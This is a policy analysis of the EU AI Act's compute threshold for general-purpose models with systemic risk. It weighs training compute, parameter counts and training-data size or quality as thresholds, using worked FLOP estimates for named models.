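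Energy has similar weaknesses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 5.6 million chip-hours in the Commission's example for 10^25 FLOP would use up to about 3.9 gigawatt-hours. Newer chips do more operations with the same electricity, so an energy threshold would need regular revision. Energy is more useful as a check on what a provider reports. If a company declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP but its electricity use suggests five times that, the Commission has a reason to look further.

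### What training compute fails to capture

Models once gained most of their abilities in pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. They now gain more in post-training, the later stages that shape how they answer and reason, through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or useful answers. The Commission counts post-training compute towards the threshold, but a small amount can improve a model considerably. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 45% to 68% with about 2% of its original compute.

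Larger models show the effect too. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses a fifth of its total compute on post-training, the total is 8.75 × 10^24 FLOP. This is still below the threshold, although post-training may have made the model far more capable.

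The threshold does not count the compute a model uses to reason when it answers a question. A model takes about 2 operations per active parameter to produce each token, so with 100 billion active parameters, a 100-token answer takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer is often better but takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, a hundred times more. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out because it comes after the model reaches its users. That is reasonable for a threshold aimed at developers, but developers train models to reason at length, so they are partly responsible for the extra ability.

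Another problem is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, to write 10 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues would not count that compute when other developers could reuse the data, partly because an auditor cannot easily tell which texts a machine wrote. They acknowledge that Recital 111 does count it, so a provider following their method could arrive at a total that the Commission would reject.

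They would, however, count the compute used to generate data for a model's own training when that data has little value to anyone else. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took only about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. If language models start to learn more through self-play, the definition of training compute will matter as much as the threshold.

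### Does better efficiency call for a lower threshold?

Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured these gains by training small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly 1.9-fold a year.

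At that pace, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep catching models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall to that figure.

The estimate is uncertain, however, because it rests on a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. In his invented example, a technique saves 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Tests on small models would then understate progress at the frontier. They would also be a poor guide to how quickly models trained with less compute catch up, because a company using a tenth of the frontier's compute would gain less from the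 same technique, which weakens the case for a lower threshold.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which further weakens the argument that efficiency gains call for a lower threshold. If every developer becomes twice as efficient, the best models improve too, and a model that only matches the GPT-4 of 2023 is no longer among the leaders in 2026. Under this definition, efficiency supports a lower threshold only when some developers gain much more than others and match the leaders with a fraction of their compute.

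Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that its rivals had better algorithms. But lowering the threshold far enough to catch every unusually efficient model would also catch a much larger number of ordinary ones. The Commission can instead designate the efficient models individually.

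Erben and colleagues give two reasons for raising the threshold. The first is that society adapts. Once companies have defences against a certain kind of automated attack, a model capable of it is less dangerous than when the ability was new. The European Commission also mentions "potential societal adaptation" as a reason the class may change. The second is that a regulator can examine only a limited number of models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. With 15 models in the class, that is between two and three people per model, but with 150, each person would have about four models.

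Staffing is a good practical argument but a weak legal one. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art and does not mention its workload. Providers also have to evaluate their own models, so the AI Office could concentrate on testing a few and check the paperwork for the rest.

### The acceleration of 2026

New data from OpenAI have made the effect of efficiency harder to judge. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

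There are at least two possible explanations. If OpenAI found much better algorithms, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do more than before, which strengthens the case for a lower threshold. If OpenAI simply began much larger training runs, 10^25 FLOP is further behind the frontier than it was, which strengthens the case for a higher threshold.

A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly reflects catching up. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had not been exploiting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The explanation fits the timing but does not separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, and the loss figures alone cannot do so either.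 The Commission could ask OpenAI for the training compute of each model, which would help considerably in separating the two.

The main assumption of the JRC study is that compute will keep growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. Erben and colleagues expect this to hold, but they name a reversal as one of two developments that could undermine their approach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica.

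Pachocki has also proposed using loss as a limit. Each company would agree not to train below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper behind the 6ND formula, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into that stage. For the EU, loss would have one advantage over compute, since it directly reflects better algorithms and data. But the Commission would need a common test text that no developer had seen, and a loss limit would still not capture the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

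### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list stops in mid-2025, so it undercounts the models on the market now. It gives a compute estimate for 25 of them. For the other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they are probably above the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below it, but Epoch cannot confidently rule them out.

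Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. On another page, Epoch AI names a third, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

The next table shows how many of the 25 models with estimates would be above each of five possible thresholds.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Reason for choosing it | Models above it, out of 25 |
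|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^24 | Same ability as 10^25 in 2023 | 25, plus many smaller models not on the list |
| 10^25 | Current law | 25, including two estimated at exactly 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^25 | A tenth of the largest known run | 4, with two more exactly on the line |
| 10^26 | JRC study's proposal | 2 |
| 5 × 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run if growth has continued since Grok 4 | 0 |

The forecasts show the number of models above 10^25 growing quickly, but they differ on how quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues forecast the count at three dates up to August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to use for planning.

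Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. These counts include only models that Epoch considers notable, and they treat all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. The Commission's list could be longer if it counted some versions separately.

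A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover a much steadier number of models. Epoch also counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is 3, and the central projection for 2030 is 11. But in the boom scenario it is 56, so even a moving threshold could cover dozens of models if many companies kept pace with the leader.

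### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

There is some historical support for raising the threshold to 10^26. When negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, Google had just announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold was about a fifth of the largest run. A fifth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 is 10^26. Raising the threshold to that level would restore roughly the position that lawmakers originally chose, and it would match the figure in California, New York and South Korea.

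A threshold of 10^26 FLOP fits the study's own target, the top 10 to 20 models, less well. Among the 25 models with estimates on Epoch's list, the tenth largest is at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the twentieth at 1.2 × 10^25, so catching the top 10 to 20 in mid-2025 would have required a threshold between those figures. If all eight models without estimates were larger than Claude Opus 4, the tenth largest would be at 1.5 × 10^26 and the twentieth at 3.0 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have caught at least ten models only in that extreme case.

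The number of models above 10^26 has since grown. Epoch's central projection was for 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, so the count would have passed through the 10-to-20 range during 2026. An ordinary delegated act takes about nine months. If the Commission started in December 2026, a new threshold of 10^26 would apply from about September 2027 and would probably cover well over 20 models by then. Some of these would be too old to still be considered advanced.

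The target of 20 models also needs a better justification. The study bases it mainly on how many models a regulator can handle, but leaves the AI Office's capacity as an open question. It also doesn't explain why the twentieth model should carry the extra duties and the twenty-first should not. Under Article 3(64), a target of 20 is too broad if the fifteenth-best model is far behind the fifth, and too narrow if 30 models are nearly equal.

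### Three ways to keep the threshold current

A single increase would soon be out of date, so Erben and colleagues examine three ways of making the threshold move.

One option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would drop below it. The rule is simple, but its reliance on known runs is a serious weakness. Leading developers have disclosed little about their compute since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing by a factor of five each year, they had reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^26, ten times the threshold based on Grok 4.

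The Commission has better information than Epoch, because providers must notify it of models above the threshold and document their training compute. But if it set the threshold at exactly a tenth of a confidential figure, it would reveal that figure. Companies could also exploit the rule. If one of them announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with as much compute as Claude Opus 4 would fall below it. Erben and colleagues warn of this kind of strategic disclosure. They add that developers would struggle to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their obligations, and that the rule would not account for better algorithms.

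An automatic formula may also be unlawful. Each new record would change the threshold without giving Parliament and the Council a chance to object, a right Article 290 TFEU gives them over every delegated act. The Commission could argue that they accepted the formula when they let the act pass, but that argument would be risky to test in court.

Another way is to review the threshold at fixed intervals. This gives companies notice and leaves time to consult experts. But a breakthrough may come just after a review, and companies may time their training runs or announcements to suit the calendar. Erben and colleagues calculate that with a review every six months, the Commission would have to allow for frontier compute doubling before the next one.

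That calculation leaves out the time needed to change the law. If a delegated act takes nine months and then applies for six, the evidence behind it is 15 months old by the end. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about 7.5-fold in that time. With twice-yearly reviews, the Commission would also start work on a second act before the first had taken effect. Assessments could be published that often, but most could not lead to a new threshold.

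The last option is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body such as the AI Office. Such a body can react as soon as something changes, and its staff build up knowledge that a committee meeting only occasionally would lack. But it needs more people, and companies would find it harder to predict when the threshold might change.

The JRC study is inconsistent about whether reviews should be periodic or continuous. Its summary recommends reviews twice a year, the chapter on implementation leans towards continuous assessment, and the conclusion proposes continuous assessment "rather than fixed intervals". The AI Office could do both by monitoring developments continuously and publishing its findings on set dates. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of how the threshold will change.

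The Commission could go further by putting a timetable of thresholds into a delegated act. It might set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP from October 2027 and 5 × 10^26 from October 2028. Parliament and the Council could examine both figures in advance, and companies could plan for them. If compute grew more slowly than expected, the Commission would have to amend the act before the second date, or the presumption would no longer cover leading models.

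### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues answer five of her objections. One is that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete, a problem their proposals for updating the thresholds are meant to solve.

The most serious objection is that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, and small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a small model without lowering the threshold for everyone. This is legally correct, but designation moves the work from the companies to the AI Office, which has to discover the model, examine it and prepare a decision that would survive a court challenge. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how quickly the AI Office can do this.

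Hooker also objects that neither 10^25 nor the 10^26 figure in a former US executive order has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues largely agree, and propose covering the top 10 to 20 models as a more transparent goal. That goal makes the threshold's purpose easier to understand, but the choice of 10 to 20 is about as arbitrary as 10^25.

Hooker points out that existing rules do not address techniques such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save work. The JRC study shows how hard it can be to account for them. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that restricts parameters to very few values so that additions can replace most multiplications. By that formula, a model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B would count as about 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, well below the current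 threshold. But they derive 0.16 from the energy BitNet saves, while the Act counts operations regardless of how much energy they use.

Her remaining objection is that training compute ignores data quality and other sources of ability. Erben and colleagues say that regulators can account for better data when they adjust the threshold. This works for improvements that spread across the industry, but not for a single developer with exceptionally good data, because one threshold applies to every model.

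### Who wants the threshold changed?

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as MLex reported in July 2025. France's interest is clear from Epoch's list, which puts two models from the Paris-based company Mistral above the current threshold and far below 10^26 FLOP. Mistral Large is listed at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. Helping local companies may still be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it is not the reason given in Article 51(3), which concerns the state of the art.

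Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who has warned of its risks, also support revising the threshold, combined with a way to rebut a model's classification. The existing rebuttal procedure is reserved for exceptional cases, so an easier one would matter most if the threshold stayed at 10^25.

Industry wants a higher threshold too, as CCIA's complaint about the Digital Omnibus showed. The largest companies would gain less from a move to 10^26 than the public debate might suggest, because their newest models would probably still be classed as having systemic risk. The change would mainly benefit smaller developers and large companies that still sell older models.

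Few people now call for a lower threshold, as Philipp Hacker did in 2023. Critics who worry mainly about discrimination or false information care less about the exact figure, because much smaller models can also produce both.

Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 but had still not committed to one in April 2026. It appears not to have published a draft delegated act by early December 2026. The Commission says it aims to single out the most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold for as long as frontier models keep using more training compute. Until it acts, the presumption covers a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP even if the leading models use more than a hundred times as much.

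## Can the number of parameters serve as a threshold?

Annex XIII lists "the number of parameters of the model" as its first criterion but sets no figure for it. A parameter threshold would be simpler to apply than the compute threshold but worse at identifying the most advanced models. Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability unless one also knows how much data the model was trained on, how many parameters process each token, and whether the model was trained on the outputs of a stronger one.

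The Commission could set a number for this criterion under Article 52(4), which would guide its designations without triggering any duties. It could also try to make parameter count an "indicator" of high-impact capabilities under Article 51(3), so that models above a certain size would be classified as having systemic risk without a designation. Parameter count suits Article 51(3) better than user numbers do, because it is at least a property of the model. But Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and parameter count is not one.

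### The case for counting parameters

A developer chooses the number of parameters when it designs a model, so it normally has an exact figure before training begins. Training compute, by contrast, rises if the run lasts longer than planned or the developer adds more fine-tuning. The parameter count also does not depend on chip utilisation or on how the law treats synthetic data.

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the files containing its parameters), anyone can check the parameter count. For example, Llama 3.1 405B stores each parameter in 2 bytes, so its files take up about 810 gigabytes. The files contain no comparable record of training compute.

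Even then, the count can be slightly ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters by the company's usual count, but the published files contain 685 billion. The extra 14 billion belong to a module that predicts further ahead in the text. The difference is about 2%, far less than the 30% error that the Commission allows in compute estimates.

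### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

The Act's only parameter figure concerns general-purpose models, not models with systemic risk. Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its Q&A, treats models as general enough to perform a wide range of tasks if they have "at least a billion of parameters" and learned from a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next token.

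In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission replaced this figure with the indicative test, which is based on training compute (10^23 FLOP) and output type. It chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission favoured language over other output types because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

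Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP and raised the figure after a public consultation. Several of the models used to set the lower figure came from academic groups and non-profits, and the Commission decided that these models were not typical of those the Act should cover. Even the higher figure covers many models. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that used that much compute and another 126 that may have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

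Parameter count and training compute can classify the same models in opposite ways. A threshold of 2 billion parameters would include the Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters and exclude the one with 600 million, while the training compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP does the reverse.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Until 2022, developers improved language models mostly by making them larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that this wasted compute. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a developer with a larger compute budget should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

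They tested the finding by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data:

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered only Gopher, the weaker model.

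Developers have since trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B, and the smallest model in the Commission's guidelines had 60,000 tokens per parameter. The main reason is the cost of running a model after training, which the Chinchilla calculation leaves out. A model with 35 billion parameters instead of 70 billion saves about 7 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it processes. Over 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than it took to train Chinchilla. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben et al.) notes that such economic pressure may stop models from growing.

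This also makes a parameter threshold easy to avoid. Suppose the threshold were 200 billion. A developer planning a model like Llama 3.1 405B could instead train one with 199 billion parameters on about 32 trillion tokens. Training would use the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would probably have similar ability and be cheaper to run. Staying below a compute threshold, by contrast, usually means giving up some ability.

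### Total and active parameters

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

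DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives two very different results, depending on which count one uses:

Active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting only active parameters gives a compute estimate of a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all parameters gives six times the threshold. The first estimate is correct, because the Act's threshold is a number of operations and an idle expert performs none. Erben and colleagues also count only active parameters.

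The hardware figures confirm this. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. At the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, that allows at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower result is 35% of this maximum, which is a plausible level of utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, but even at that speed the higher result is about three times the maximum.

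The Commission's guidelines could mislead a provider here, because their formula uses total parameters and has no version for mixture-of-experts models. A provider that overlooked the formula's restriction to dense models could notify the Commission of a model that the presumption does not cover. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which is built on V3, is also below the threshold, at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP if post-training took 20% of its total compute.

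A parameter threshold would have to specify either total or active parameters, and both give odd results. A threshold of 500 billion total parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than 11 times as much compute. It would also cover Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters. A threshold of 100 billion active parameters would cover Gopher but not DeepSeek-V3, a far more capable model.

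Combined models are even harder to assess. Erben and colleagues ask how to count ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer joins into one mixture-of-experts model. The total parameter count would be up to ten times that of a single component. They would count only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the threshold, because joining models mostly pools existing abilities. The European Commission's guidelines include the compute used to produce pre-existing weights, which appears to give 10^26 FLOP.

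Parameter counts are also hard to compare across different kinds of model. Some image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the amount of calculation also depends on the picture's size. Other models have half their parameters set to zero in a regular pattern so that specialised chips can skip them.

### Small models that match larger ones

Small models can also gain abilities from larger ones through distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its larger model R1. DeepSeek reported that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The small model was far weaker at most other things, but a parameter threshold would not detect such a specialised skill.

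Later gains have been broader. In April 2025 Alibaba said that Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, could rival its Qwen2.5-72B from the previous year. The smaller model has an eighteenth of the larger one's parameters, and training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a ninth of the larger one's compute. In February 2026 the company reported that a new model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters outperformed a 2025 model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active.

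Compute thresholds also miss many of these models, especially since the Commission does not count the compute used to train a distilled model's parent. But it is often right to exclude them, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced models at the time.

Size still limits what a model can do. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold at most about 250 megabytes of facts, however long it trains. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem less able to reason flexibly across different subjects. They cite a 2025 study which suggests that reasoning improves markedly across a range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters. These findings support using a parameter count as a rough minimum for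 generality, as Recital 98 does. A parameter count is much less useful for telling a leading model from an ordinary one, since both are usually far above that minimum.

### Undisclosed parameter counts

The public cannot check the parameter counts of most leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not disclose the size of their flagship models. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, for example, when it released the model in March 2023. Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from a company's chips, but they cannot tell from the chips alone how the company divided that compute between parameters and data.

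The AI Office has better access because it can request providers' documentation, which must include "the architecture and number of parameters" under Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Annex XII, on the same site, lists the same item among the information for companies that build products on the model. Neither annex specifies whether the number means total or active parameters, although a proper description of the architecture should make both counts clear.

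Parameter count can also help a provider that contests its classification. The European Commission strongly advises such providers to submit the number of parameters, along with details of the data, architecture and training methods. A provider whose model passed 10^25 FLOP might point out that the model is small and that further training was barely improving it. Test results would be stronger evidence, but the Commission expects notification before training begins, when no results are available yet.

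### What the criterion adds to a designation

Parameter count is most useful for estimating what hardware a model needs, and therefore who can run it. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the chips must normally hold all the parameters, including those in experts that are idle for a given token. The active count largely determines how much calculation each token takes.

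The table assumes that models are compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which is common. It leaves out the additional memory a model needs while running. The last row shows the smallest model in the Commission's guidelines.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 336 GB |
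| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 203 GB |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 140 GB |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 35 GB |
| Commission's example | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.3 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 would need at least five H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, while the Commission's example would fit on a phone. More capable models are also becoming easier to run. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters and runs on a single 80 GB chip. OpenAI reported that the model scored nearly as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, which the company had released four months earlier.

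For models with public weights, a low parameter count can be a reason for more concern. If two such models are equally good at finding software flaws, and one runs on a laptop while the other needs a server, many more people can use the first without supervision. The provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For a model available only through its provider's servers, size matters much less, because users need no special hardware and the provider can cut off access.

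Annex XIII does not specify whether a higher parameter count should weigh for or against designation. The natural reading is that it favours designation, as a sign of ability. To use the criterion to judge how far a model could spread, the Commission could amend it under Article 52(4) to distinguish total from active parameters and to consider the memory the model needs and whether its weights are public. It could then treat a large active count as weak evidence of ability, and a small total count as a reason to look more closely at an openly available model that had already done well in tests.

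## Can the size or quality of the training data serve as a threshold?

Criterion (b) of Annex XIII, as given on the EU AI Act website, is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". Neither size nor quality would work as a numerical threshold. Developers can count tokens, but the count measures only size and is a weak guide to what a model can do. Quality matters much more, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The subject matter of the data is more useful to the Commission because it can point to particular dangers that compute and parameter counts miss.

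### Same data, different models

Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The 405B version took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the 8B version, the smallest, the 6ND formula gives:

8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

A threshold based on the number of training tokens cannot separate Llama 3.1 405B from Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The larger model took about fifty times as much compute, while the smaller one used 7% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported MMLU scores of 88.6% for the larger model and 73.0% for the smaller one.

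The same is true of Apertus 1.5, an open model family from a group of Swiss research institutions. Swiss AI (2026) published a single data summary for the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which lists 17 trillion tokens for both. If each version processed all of that text once, the larger one used almost nine times as much training compute.

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would also cover some very small models. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the compute threshold. However, a developer could train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 9 trillion tokens, use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and stay below the token threshold.

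Data size may become even less informative as developers run short of new text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A developer that has run out of new text can still build a larger model or train on the same text again, so leading and ordinary models could end up with data sets of similar size.

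### Why token counts are hard to compare

The number of tokens in a dataset depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each developer chooses its own. Meta reported that on a sample of English, Llama 2's tokeniser averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94. A collection of 35 trillion characters would contain 11.0 trillion tokens by the older tokeniser and 8.9 trillion by the newer one. Switching to the newer tokeniser would therefore take a model trained on that collection below a threshold of 10 trillion tokens. The differences between languages are larger still. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

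Counting characters or bytes would remove most of this problem, but a threshold would still have to specify whether repeated text counts once or each time the model processes it. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024), the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, contained about 3.3 trillion distinct tokens. The model processed about 10 trillion tokens in total because it went over some parts many times. It processed ordinary web pages 1.2 times on average and one body of machine-written text almost 14 times. Training compute has to be calculated from the larger figure, but a data threshold could use either.

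When a model trains on the same text more than once, the amount of useful data lies between the amount of distinct text and the total amount processed. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure the value of repetition and found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but that further passes helped less and less.

Images and audio have no natural token count. A common method cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so the count depends on the image's resolution and the patch size. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 tokens with 16-pixel patches, while a 336-by-336-pixel image gives 576 with 14-pixel patches. A billion images could therefore count as 196 billion or 576 billion tokens. The gap is wider for speech, where an hour is roughly 12,000 tokens as a transcript but 180,000 if the developer converts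 the audio directly at 50 tokens a second.

A threshold based on data size must specify whether to count tokens before or after filtering. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training data, started from 240 trillion tokens of web text and kept about 4 trillion for its main data set. The discarded 98% still affected the result, because a larger pool allows stricter selection.

Machine-generated text is harder still to count, because developers can produce as much of it as they can afford. While developing its model Kimi K2 in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained one version on the same encyclopaedia text ten times, and another once on each of ten machine-written paraphrases of that text. Both versions processed roughly the same number of tokens, but on a test of short factual questions the first answered 23.8% correctly and the second 28.9%. The second data set had about ten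 times as many distinct tokens as the first, but hardly any new facts.

### What would "quality" mean?

Good data could mean data that is accurate, varied, difficult or rich in a particular subject. These properties often conflict. A set of checked encyclopaedia articles is accurate but narrow, while a programming forum full of mistakes may teach a model how people find and correct errors. A regulator also has reason to see quality differently from a developer. A complete and accurate library of papers on making viruses more transmissible is excellent data for a developer building a biology model, but a warning sign to the Commission.

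The ISO/IEC 5259 series of general standards, published from 2024, sets out ways to measure properties such as the accuracy and completeness of data for machine learning. These measures do not combine into a score that predicts how capable a language model will be.

Developers mostly define data quality by test results. They train small models on several candidate data sets and keep the data that produces the best scores. For the FineWeb-Edu data set, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a program that needs less compute to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A small model trained on a sample of the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered pages.

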